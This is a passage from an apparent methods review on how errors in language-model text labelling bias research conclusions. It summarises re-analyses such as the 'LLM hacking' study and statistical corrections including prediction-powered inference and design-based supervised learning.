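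The sample in Moore and colleagues' study shows the same distortion. Recall was 0.96 over all 560 messages but 0.76 on the 280 random ones, and pooled precision fell from 0.61 to 0.39. Adding extra yeses should not bias precision for a single code, so the fall in precision probably reflects the mix of codes. Each code contributed ten matched messages, while common codes supply most of the yeses in a random sample. Some of these common codes, such as grand significance, were among the least precise. On the random messages, the model labelled 49 cases yes, and the human majority labelled 25 yes. These counts are a better guide to the typical overcount in the logs than any figure from the full sample, though they are small and combine all 28 codes.

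Hicke and Tomlinson sampled equal numbers of conversations that the model had labelled completed, partially completed and not completed, although it labels most conversations as completed. One author agreed with 52% of the model's labels in the sample, and the other with 39%. When they reweighted the sample to match the mix of the model's labels in the whole collection, these estimates rose to 72% and 81% respectively. The second author's figure rose more because that author almost always accepted "completed", the most common label, and rarely accepted either of the others.

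The higher figures are no more reassuring than the low kappas. The published counts imply that a program that labelled every conversation as completed would agree with the first author about 70% of the time and with the second about 92%. The model agreed with one author only slightly more often than that program would, and with the other clearly less often.

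## Re-analyses of what labelling errors do to research findings

Precision and recall determine how far off a single count will be. Most studies then compare counts between groups, such as two sets of users or two political parties. This comparison can be wrong even with good labels if the labeller's errors differ between the groups, while poor labels can still give a correct comparison if the errors are the same in both.

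### Two groups with equal true rates

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people seek comfort from a chatbot more often at night than during the day. In truth, 20% of conversations contain a request for comfort both day and night. But people write more emotionally at night, so the labeller answers "yes" more readily to night-time conversations, whether or not they contain a request.

| | Day | Night |
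|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True requests for comfort | 200 | 200 |
| True requests the labeller finds | 160 (80%) | 180 (90%) |
| Other conversations it wrongly labels "yes" | 40 of 800 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Reported requests | 200 (20%) | 260 (26%) |

The researcher would report a difference of six percentage points that does not exist, with a p-value of about 0.001. An ordinary validation check would not reveal the problem, because the labeller classifies 91% of the 2,000 conversations correctly and has a kappa of 0.73. More data would make the false finding look more certain. With 100,000 conversations in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5.6 to 6.4 points.

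The same error rates can also hide a real difference. If the true rate were 28% by day and 20% at night, the labeller would report 26% for both.

In general, let $p$ be the true rate in a group, $R$ the labeller's recall there, and $F$ its false-positive rate, the share of the other texts that it wrongly labels "yes". Then

$$\text{reported rate} = R\,p + F\,(1 - p)$$

If $R$ and $F$ are the same in both groups, the reported difference is

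$$(R - F)(p_1 - p_2)$$

Error rates that are equal across groups therefore shrink a real difference but can't create one. With a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, a true difference of ten points appears as 7.5 points. If either rate differs between the groups, the reported difference can be too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated the effect of labelling errors with 10,000 invented patient records. A labeller reads the notes for signs of an adverse reaction, and the researcher uses the labels to estimate how much a new drug raises the risk. The true effect was 1.0 on the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses. The least accurate of three labellers, which got 15% of the records wrong at random, gave the closest estimate, 0.62. The second labelled 93.6% of the records correctly, but it missed 25% of the reactions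 among patients on the new drug and only 1% among the others, which lowered the estimate to 0.37. The third labelled 93.8% correctly but missed mostly reactions in the comparison group, which raised the estimate to 1.43.

Studies of chatbots can have the same problem, because changing the prompt also changes how the replies are written. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and compared several ways of prompting them. A scorer that combined fixed rules with a language model labelled whether each reply made an unsupported claim. Its overall F1 was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt.

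In a separate check on 300 matched cases, the scorer's labels showed a rate of unsupported claims 9.3 points higher after a follow-up that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. With the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points, and its confidence interval included zero. The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, so the study shows that two automatic labellers can give different results for the same comparison, but not which one is right. The false-positive rates are also rough, because they come from 48 replies per prompt, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

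### Thirty-seven tasks and 2,361 hypotheses

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labelling errors change a conclusion in real data. The team took 37 tasks from 21 published datasets, on subjects such as politeness, hate speech and party manifestos. Eighteen models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families labelled the texts, with five to seven prompts for each task. The team used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses.

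Each hypothesis compares how common a label is in two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour manifestos. About half of the groupings used information from the original dataset, such as the author's gender, and the rest split the texts by a keyword. The team ran each test once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels, and counted a model-based conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human-based one.

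"Large Language Model Hacking" uses the term "LLM hacking" for a wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings. The name comes from p-hacking, which is trying different analyses until one of them is statistically significant. LLM hacking can be deliberate, but it can also happen when researchers choose a reasonable set-up in good faith and by bad luck reach a wrong conclusion. The paper distinguishes four kinds of error.

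| Error | With human labels | With model labels | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive (Type I) | No significant difference | Significant difference | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| False negative (Type II) | Significant difference | No significant difference | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Wrong sign (Type S) | Significant difference | Significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
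| Overall risk | | | 31% | 50% | 53% |
| Wrong size (Type M) | Significant difference | Same direction, different size | Off by 41% on average | Off by 77% on average | Not reported |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{Type I} + \text{Type II} + \text{Type S}}{2}$$

It leaves out errors in the size of differences, which were common even when the model's labels led to the right conclusion. With GPT-4o's labels, only 2.7% of the correctly detected differences were within 10% of the size found with human labels.

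The strongest models tested led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time, hardly better than random labels. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. Among the Llama models, the risk fell from 50% with 1 billion parameters to 37% with 8 billion, but only to 32% with 70 billion. These figures may not hold for the much stronger models released since.

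Random labels seldom produced false positives, because random errors are spread evenly over the two groups. GPT-4o produced them more than three times as often, although its labels were far more accurate, which suggests that its errors often fell more heavily on one group. Some of the 26% probably comes from "null" hypotheses with small real differences that narrowly missed significance with the human labels and reached it with slightly different ones.

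The risk of a wrong conclusion varied by task, from as low as 5% for detecting humour to above 65% with some models for classifying ideology, factual accuracy and the framing of an issue. A high score on the labels did not guarantee a correct conclusion. In one task on essays, a set-up with a weighted F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Weighted F1 can stay high when a model does badly on a rare category.

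### Choosing a set-up to get a result

A dishonest researcher can try several combinations of model and prompt and report only the one that gives the desired answer. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination produced a significant difference. For 98.1% of the hypotheses with a significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination produced no significant difference, and for 68.3%, at least one produced a significant difference in the opposite direction.

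With 18 models and at least five prompts, each task had 90 or more combinations, and some of the models were very weak. When Baumann and colleagues kept only the seven best models, at least one combination still gave a false positive for 69.7% of the null hypotheses. That share is high, but for the other 30% or so, none of the 35 or more combinations gave one. If the combinations had erred independently, each with a risk of about one in four, almost every hypothesis would have had at least one false positive, so different models and prompts evidently tend to make the same mistakes.

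Readers of the published article can't easily detect this kind of selection, because rerunning the reported set-up may well produce the same labels. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them. Ordinary registration gives weaker protection here than in an experiment, because a researcher can privately try every available model before registering.

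Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose getting round this by registering the prompt and the analysis, then running them on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this with 20 models, 11 set-ups and two tasks in which the true answer was known. One task was to judge whether peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, had been written by AI. The other was to identify on which of two consecutive days a person had eaten fewer calories, in a dataset where neither day was lower on average.

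Recent models could still produce false results, but 73.9% of those in the first task and 72.7% in the second did not recur with the next model. In the registered test, seven set-ups had produced a false result with the previous model, and only one did so again with the next model, xAI's Grok 4.20.

The calorie figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Thomas and colleagues counted a result as false if the model chose the second day for at least 53 of 100 people. A model choosing at random would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so about 69% of its false results would not recur. The peer reviews are better evidence because every "AI" label there is an error.

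### What predicted a wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues used a regression to find which features of a test went with wrong conclusions, and they describe closeness to the significance threshold as the strongest predictor. When the p-value from the human labels was near 0.05, the rate of false positives approached 70%, since changing a few labels is enough to move a borderline result across the threshold. A researcher without human labels can't compute that p-value, but the one from the model's labels is also a useful warning. False findings and missed ones both peaked when it was close to 0.05, though they remained common further away.

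The detailed breakdown differs slightly from that summary. Whether the original analysis had found a significant difference accounted for 56.6% of the variance the regression explained, the task for 20.8%, the distance from the threshold for 10.2%, and the F1 score for 7.7%. The regression explained only about 15% of the total variance, so most of what made a particular conclusion wrong remained unpredictable.

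Prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance, but prompts may still matter. The regression included only whether a prompt contained examples and whether it was detailed or brief, and just 21 of the 199 prompts had examples. It also held the F1 score constant, and Baumann and colleagues point out that better prompts help mainly by raising that score. Among equally accurate set-ups, a longer prompt or a few examples gave almost no further protection.

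Baumann and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the risk and how well the human coders had agreed. This is weak evidence against Nakamura and colleagues' finding that models and people have trouble with the same texts, because Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts on which human coders disagreed. Most of the tasks with a known alpha therefore had a value of exactly 1, which left little variation in agreement to correlate with the risk.

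### How often researchers are told to validate

The same team reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested language models as labellers in social science or gave guidance on using them. Of these, 85 recommended the models, at least under some conditions, and 48 of the 85 (56%) disregarded validation. By the team's count, only four papers mentioned that labelling errors could lead to false conclusions in later statistical analyses.

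The review covers methodological papers, so it does not show how many applied studies skip validation. At least 32 of the 48 papers must have measured performance on real datasets, since 77 of all 93 did, but they presumably lacked advice to check the model again on each new task. Most of the papers that did discuss validation relied on simple performance scores, which would not have caught the false difference between day and night.

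### Published estimates under different models

Other re-analyses replace the labels in a published study with a model's and check whether the finding holds. Yang and Wang did this with a randomised trial of a reading programme among 5,494 American pupils in their first two years of school. Trained graders had scored the pupils' argumentative essays, and the programme raised scores on social studies topics with an effect size of 0.44. Eight language models then graded the same essays with the same rubric. The programme still had a significant positive effect with every model, but the estimates were smaller, ranging from 0.19 with the small open model Olmo 3 7B to 0.35 with Gemma 3 27B.

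A policymaker comparing this programme with an alternative could reach opposite decisions depending on which end of that range they used. Choosing the model that agreed best with the graders would not have solved the problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the human scores, 0.73, but gave a modest estimate of the effect. Gemma's estimate was the closest to the original, although its correlation was only 0.65.

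The second study concerned economic news on Russian state television. Crowd workers had labelled news fragments, and the original analysis found that officials were more likely to appear in connection with good news than with bad. Labels from some models reproduced this result, but labels from others reversed it, so that officials seemed more likely to be blamed for bad news.

A project by Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu covered many more studies. In posts about its results, Yang (2025) reports that rerunning the original analyses with labels from different models gave highly variable estimates and often changed the conclusions. A few worked examples in the prompt made the labels only marginally more reliable, and the benefit soon levelled off.

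According to third-party reading notes, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, the re-analysis covered 14 political science studies, 15 models and more than 300 million labels. The notes report that the conclusion changed 37% of the time, meaning a change in sign or statistical significance, according to a companion page, *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*. This figure is close to Baumann and colleagues' estimate for strong models, but the two measure different things. Some of the original labels in the 14 studies came from older text-classification software, so a changed conclusion in those cases does not necessarily mean that the language model's labels were worse.

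### A sign reversal with 2026 models

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, repeated the exercise with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemma 4. They used three datasets fully labelled by people and ran the same regression with each set of model labels.

The worst results came from about 2,900 tweets by American legislators, labelled civil or uncivil. With the human labels, Republicans' tweets were less often uncivil than Democrats', after adjusting for chamber and gender. All ten language-model set-ups reversed this difference, and eight of the ten estimates were statistically significant. Including examples in the prompt did not prevent the reversal. It occurred with GPT-5.5 mini both without examples, when the model was the least accurate of the ten and mislabelled 48% of the tweets, and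 with examples, when it was the most accurate.

Model labels reproduced the human-based estimates better in the other two datasets. In one, which tracked how often articles conveyed a political threat over the years, GPT-5.5 with examples came very close to the human-based estimate, while other models overstated or understated the trend. In the other, on negative campaign advertisements, the best models matched the human-based estimate for incumbents, and the weaker ones overstated it.

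Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had expected trouble with the tweets, because the models' accuracy on them varied a lot between categories. Even the best set-up missed 47% of the uncivil tweets. The case shows that newer models can still do badly on a social category and can all be wrong in the same direction. Because even the best set-up missed so many tweets, the case does not prove that a highly accurate model from 2026 would reverse a finding.

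The models often mislabelled the same tweets. For an average pair of the five best set-ups, both mislabelled 52% of the tweets that at least one of them mislabelled, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. This overlap weakens the common safeguard of repeating an analysis with several models and trusting the result if they agree. A researcher who did that here would have found that ten set-ups agreed on the sign, and would probably have published the opposite of what the human labels show.

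### If the human labels are wrong

Most of these re-analyses measure error against labels that people assigned. As Nakamura and colleagues argue, the model is not always wrong when its label differs from a person's, so some of the conclusions counted as wrong may rest on readings of the text that are as defensible as the human coders'.

This affects Baumann and colleagues' 31% more than their other results. They treated the human labels as free of error, and acknowledge that the true risk could be higher or lower. The figure also lacks a human baseline, because nobody knows what share of the conclusions would have changed if a second team of coders had labelled the same texts. The models would look poor beside a human share of 5%, but about as good as people if it were 25%. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera raise a similar complaint about an earlier study, which compared several models with a single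 pool of crowd workers and found the people more stable.

Two other features of the study limit this problem. It excluded texts on which coders disagreed, which removed many of the contestable cases, at least in the tasks where several people had labelled each text. And one of the riskiest tasks, classifying the ideology of tweets, had an objectively correct answer, so differences of interpretation can't explain the errors there.

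The finding that almost any result can be produced depends much less on the human labels. When two set-ups give significant differences in opposite directions, at least one of them is misleading, whatever the truth is. The conflict is less clear when only one result is significant, because p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 hardly disagree.

The legislators' tweets show how hard it can be to decide which labels are wrong. The models may mislabel incivility in the same way because they were trained on similar data, or the human coders may have judged the two parties by different standards. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, reproduced the human-based estimate, but they had trained it on the human labels, so it would have learned any bias the coders had. New labels from several people who could not see which party a tweet came from would be better evidence.

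## Statistical methods for testing and correcting model labels

Researchers can use a small set of human labels to decide whether a model may replace human coders, or to correct results computed from the model's labels. These uses need different methods. A model as good as a typical coder can still give a biased estimate, and correction can remove the bias even when the model is worse than any coder.

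### The alternative annotator test

An F1 of 0.7 does not show whether a model may replace a coder, because a human coder might score no better against other coders. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the model with one coder at a time. The model and at least three people label the same texts. The researcher sets one coder aside and calculates, for each text, the share of the remaining coders who agree with the model and the share who agree with the coder set aside. Whichever has the higher share wins that text, and equal shares are a tie.

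Let $\rho_{\text{model}}$ be the share of texts that the model wins or ties, and $\rho_{\text{coder}}$ the share that the coder wins or ties. The model beats this coder if a paired t-test rejects the hypothesis

$$\rho_{\text{model}} \le \rho_{\text{coder}} - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) reflects the model's lower cost. Ties count as wins for both sides, so an epsilon of 0.2 allows the model to lose up to 20 more texts per hundred than it wins. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, because they are expensive, 0.15 for trained coders and 0.1 for crowd workers.

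Suppose that on 100 texts the coder wins 12, the model wins 8 and the rest are ties. The model trails by four percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.5 points. It passes the test against the coder with an epsilon of 0.2 (p < 0.001), but not with an epsilon of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.09).

The researcher repeats the comparison, setting aside each coder in turn, and adjusts the p-values because running several tests makes a win by chance more likely. The winning rate is the share of coders that the model beats, and the model passes if this rate is at least one half.

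Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed on six datasets, and at least one model passed on eight. On a ninth dataset, about the quality of summaries, models passed only when the prompt included four labelled examples. No model passed on the tenth, in which experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations.

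A model can pass on a whole dataset but fail on particular categories. In one dataset, people rated ten aspects of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. GPT-4o passed overall, but every model failed on four of the aspects. Calderon and colleagues note that the difficult aspects often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A researcher who needs only one category should therefore test the model on that category.

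The allowance, epsilon, also strongly affects whether a model passes. When Calderon and colleagues set it above 0.3, almost every model passed on almost every dataset, and when they set it below 0.05, almost every model failed. They accept any value that the researcher can justify, but a value chosen after seeing the result would not support any conclusion.

The test needs at least 30 texts. With an epsilon of 0.2, most models that could pass did so with fewer than 100 texts, and half with fewer than 50. With an epsilon of 0.1, they needed about 100 to 150.

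### What a pass leaves open

A program that answers "no" to everything can pass the test when a category is rare. For example, three coders might each mark 5 of 100 texts, with any two coders sharing two marked texts, including one that all three marked. Compared with each coder, the program does worse on one text, better on two and equally well on the other 97. It therefore beats all three coders, even with an epsilon of 0.1.

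Similarly, in the data on summaries, human raters gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral 7B also gave mostly top scores. It was the only model that did well on consistency in the zero-shot test, even though its ratings across the dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ratings. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight in such cases. Reporting recall would also reveal the problem.

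A model can pass the test by outperforming careless coders, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to report how well the coders agreed. The result can change if the coders later resolve their disagreements and revise their labels. If the coders and the model make the same mistakes, the model's mistakes will count as wins or ties.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that errors are similar across groups. The labeller in the day and night example produced a false difference of six points, yet it might well have agreed with coders as often as they agreed with each other. Baumann and colleagues compared test results with the conclusions drawn from the labels and found that passing did not guarantee reliable conclusions.

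### A version based on agreement within a panel

The alternative annotator test needs enough labels from each coder, but crowd workers often label only a few texts each. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, a team that includes all three authors of the earlier test, propose a version that does not depend on who gave each label. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts with three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the data show that the replacement lowers alpha by less than a margin:

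$$\text{margin} = 0.1 \times (1 - \alpha_{\text{people}})$$

The factor of 0.1 means that disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. Because alpha corrects for chance, the program that always answers "no" would fail. In the example above, it would lower alpha from 0.37 to about 0.18, which is more than the 0.06 that the margin allows.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason step by step, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews. None passed on a dataset about loneliness. Low human agreement can't explain that failure, because the human coders had an alpha of 0.90, which the best model lowered to 0.61.

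Adding examples to the prompt did not help overall. Few-shot prompts passed in 35.3% of combinations and zero-shot prompts in 37.3%. A majority vote over different prompts did slightly better, at 41.3%. Calderon and colleagues, however, found that four examples improved nearly all the older models they tested, and they think the examples helped on the summaries by showing the models how people distributed their scores.

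One image dataset had labels independent of the coders, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the models that passed the test were accurate. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as a typical person. Eight of these passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works on a task with clear answers. About 100 texts were often enough for the test.

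A pass means much less when people barely agree, because the margin grows with human disagreement. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once alpha among the people fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, which would exclude the labels for emotive rhetoric in the political science study above, where alpha was −0.02.

A model can also pass the test by following the majority while disagreeing with a smaller group. When Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters in a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed. When they ran the test separately in 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

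### Correcting an average

A researcher can use a model's labels without showing that they are as good as a person's. Let $f_i$ be the model's label for text $i$ and $y_i$ the label a person would give, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Over all $N$ texts,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - f_i)$$

This always holds, because the model's labels cancel out on the right. The researcher has the model's label for every text and so knows its average. The other term is the average gap between the human label and the model's, and a random sample of $n$ texts that people have labelled is enough to estimate it:

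$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{sample}} (y_j - f_j)$$

If the model labels too many texts "yes", the gap is negative and lowers the estimate. Averaged over all the samples the researcher might have drawn, the estimate equals the rate people would have found by labelling every text, however bad the model is. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a general method for means, quantiles and regression coefficients. The method's confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model.

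Suppose a model flags 12% of 10,000 conversations as requests for comfort, and people check 400 chosen at random. They find that the model wrongly flagged 20 of the 400 (5%) and missed 8 requests (2%). In this sample, the model overestimated the share of requests by 5% − 2% = 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 12% − 3% = 9%.

The gap comes from only 400 conversations, so it has sampling error. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

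$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(y - f)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1056}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.0691}{400}} \approx 0.0135$$

or 1.35 percentage points. (The formula treats the two averages as independent. They overlap slightly here, because the 400 conversations are among the 10,000, but this hardly changes the result.) If the researcher had ignored the model and used only the 400 human labels, the estimate would also have been about 9%, with a standard error of 1.43 points. All the model's labels together have improved the precision about as much as checking 50 more conversations would.

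With a more accurate model, the same 400 checks are worth much more.

| | Less accurate model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 12% | 12% |
| False flags, as a share of all conversations | 5% | 1.5% |
| Missed requests, as a share of all conversations | 2% | 0.5% |
| Corrected estimate | 9% | 11% |
| Standard error, human labels alone | 1.43 points | 1.56 points |
| Standard error, corrected estimate | 1.35 points | 0.78 points |
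| Human labels needed for the same precision without a model | about 450 | about 1,620 |

The correction removes the bias in both cases, but it saves many human labels only when the model is accurate. The less accurate model's kappa with the human labels is 0.63, within the range that outside studies of chatbot conversations reported. If that model had made a few more errors, with 6% false flags and 3% misses, the corrected estimate would still have been 9%, but its standard error would have been 1.53 points, larger than without the model.

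A refinement prevents this by multiplying the model's labels by a weight $\lambda$ (lambda):

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{sample}} (y_j - \lambda f_j)$$

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and a suitable weight keeps its variance no higher than with human labels alone. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a formula for the weight, with $N$ here counting the texts that people have not labelled:

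$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{N}{N + n} \times \frac{\text{Cov}(y, f)}{\text{Var}(f)}$$

The weight is larger when the model's labels predict the human ones well and when many texts have no human labels. In the example, it is about 0.54 for the less accurate model and lowers the standard error from 1.35 to 1.12 points. For the more accurate model, it is about 0.83 and lowers the standard error only from 0.78 to 0.73. With this weighting, the 400 checks are as informative as about 650 human labels for the less accurate model and about 1,850 for the more accurate one, so the number of human labels saved still depends mostly on the model's accuracy.

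### Corrected labels for a regression

Most studies compare groups or run regressions, so they need more than a corrected average. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed design-based supervised learning, which gives every text a corrected label to use as the outcome in a regression. The researcher first predicts the human label from the model's label and other facts about the text. If $g_i$ is that prediction, the corrected label is

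$$\tilde{y}_i = g_i + \frac{r_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - g_i)$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the text would enter the human sample. For a text that nobody checked, the corrected label is just the prediction. For a checked text, dividing by the probability makes the observed error stand in for errors in the texts that nobody checked.

In the example, each conversation's probability of being checked is 400 out of 10,000, or 0.04, so each checked conversation represents 25. If the model's own labels are used as the predictions, a false flag gets a corrected label of 1 − 25 = −24, and a missed request gets 25. These values don't describe individual conversations, but the sum of all the corrected labels estimates the total number of requests. The 1,200 flags, minus 25 × 20 for the false ones, plus 25 × 8 for the missed requests, make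 900, or 9% of the conversations. For a simple average with these predictions, the method gives the same answer as the plain correction.

The same arithmetic removes the false difference between day and night. During the day, the labeller in that example wrongly flagged 4% of conversations and missed a request in another 4%, so the average gap was zero. At night it wrongly flagged 8% and missed a request in 2%, so the average gap was −6 points. Adding that gap to the reported 26% gives the true 20%.

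The correction also makes the confidence interval much wider. With 100,000 conversations and 400 human checks in each group, the interval runs from 5.6 to 6.4 points before the correction and from about −4 to +4 after it. A real difference of three points would usually go undetected. Labelling another million conversations with the model would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human sample.

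*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides an R package for calculating such limits. A researcher who does this before hiring coders may find that the planned comparison needs either several thousand human labels or a better prompt.

### Choosing which texts people label

With a random sample, coders spend much of their time on texts the model has labelled correctly. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) introduced confidence-driven inference, which gives coders more of the texts that the model is likely to have got wrong. In the version that Baumann and colleagues used, the language model is prompted to rate its confidence in each label, and a separate statistical model is trained to predict errors from the label and this rating. Texts with a higher predicted risk of error are more likely to be selected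 for human coding. The estimate then divides each observed error by the text's probability of selection, as design-based supervised learning does, and applies a weight like the one above to the model's labels.

Suppose the less accurate model is unsure about 2,000 of the 10,000 conversations, and 600 of its 700 errors are among them. A simple random sample of 400 would include only about 80 of the unsure conversations. If people instead check 200 of the unsure ones and 200 of the rest, the standard error of the plain correction falls from 1.35 to about 1.03 points with the same amount of human work. Each checked conversation then represents 10 conversations if it came from the unsure group and 40 if it came from the rest.

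Every text needs some chance of being selected for checking. If people checked only the unsure conversations, they would miss the 100 errors that the model made confidently. If 70 of those were false flags and 30 were missed requests, the estimate would be 9.4% instead of 9%, and checking more unsure conversations would not fix it. Baumann and colleagues gave every text a chance of selection by including 10% uniform random sampling.

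If the model's stated confidence predicts its errors poorly, the method saves little human labelling, but the weighting still keeps the estimate unbiased. Gligorić and colleagues tested it on politeness, stance and bias in text, and needed over 25% fewer human labels in each case.

### Tests of the corrections

Egami and colleagues tested their method on 18 social science classification tasks. It had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Ziems and colleagues report that with only 25 human labels per task, the intervals contained the true rate more than 86% of the time, even on the tasks where the model's labels were worst. This is high for so few labels, but below the usual 95%.

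Regressions need more expert labels. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two main corrections on four datasets, using labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller models. Each regression had four explanatory variables, and they started at 200 expert labels because the corrections became unstable with fewer.

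Averaged over the datasets, both corrections came closer to the result from labelling everything by hand than the expert sample alone did. Design-based supervised learning was usually more accurate than prediction-powered inference. But on one dataset, about misinformation, it did worse than the expert labels alone at every sample size, and Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues could not find out why. Prediction-powered inference improved the estimates less, but more consistently.

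Baumann and colleagues gave each correction method between 25 and 1,000 human labels and counted how often it led to the wrong conclusion about a difference between groups. Replacing the model's labels with human ones where available did not help much, and the false positive rate stayed at 30% to 38%. Confidence-driven inference lowered it to the nominal 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it greatly.

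The corrected analyses missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture of human and model labels did. Baumann and colleagues treat this trade-off between missing real differences and finding false ones as unavoidable, and the example of day and night shows why. An uncorrected analysis detects more real differences partly because it treats thousands of doubtful labels as certain, which overstates its power and also leads it to report differences that don't exist.

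The corrections look weaker when compared with using human labels alone. Using 100 human labels and no model gave a false positive rate of about 10%. With 1,000, human labels alone gave the best balance between false positives and missed effects, with an overall error rate of about 20%. Choosing the model that performed best on the human sample lowered the risk of error by only about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

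This seems to conflict with the theory, in which a well-chosen weight makes the correction at least as precise as the human labels alone, and with the averages that Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues found. Dataset size is probably part of the explanation. Baumann and colleagues used at most about 10,000 texts per task, often far fewer, and allowed human labels to cover up to 70% of a dataset, so the model's labels often added little information. The theory also guarantees only precision in large samples, not the number of correct conclusions at a significance threshold. A company with millions of conversations and an accurate labeller has more to gain from the correction than a researcher with 2,000 tweets. For the researcher, it is worth also computing the result from the human labels alone, since this needs no extra labelling.

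### What the human sample has to be

The corrections require strong assumptions about the human labels but none about the model. People must label a random sample of the texts under study, or a sample in which the researcher knows each text's chance of selection. The study of delusional conversations sampled ten flagged and ten random messages per code, so its sample would need reweighting first. Human labels for one chatbot's messages can't be used to correct the model's labels for another's, because the model's errors may differ between them.

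Like any validation sample, the human sample must exclude the texts used to improve the prompt. If a category is rare, even a random sample may contain too few errors to estimate the gap well. For example, a category with a true rate of 1% would appear about four times in a sample of 400 conversations.

The other assumption is that the human labels capture what the researcher wants to measure. The correction moves the estimate towards the result these coders would have produced if they had labelled every text. If they miss a fifth of the requests for comfort, the corrected rate will tend to be a fifth too low, and its confidence interval will not account for the error. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to such errors, and *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends it to imperfect human labels.

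When coders disagree about a definition, the choice of coder can change an estimate more than the correction does. In Chu and colleagues' study of vulnerable users, correcting the model's count of emotional validation with one author's labels would lower it by about a third, while using the other author's would raise it by almost 40%. With a large enough sample, both corrected counts would have narrow confidence intervals.

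### Bounds for ambiguous texts

Nakamura and colleagues object that these corrections assume a single right label for every text. Where the codebook allows both answers, they propose reporting a range instead. Let $A_i$ be 1 if a text is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear. The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as "no" and the upper bound counts every one as "yes":

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1 - A_i)\,f_i \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(1 - A_i)\,f_i + A_i\right]$$

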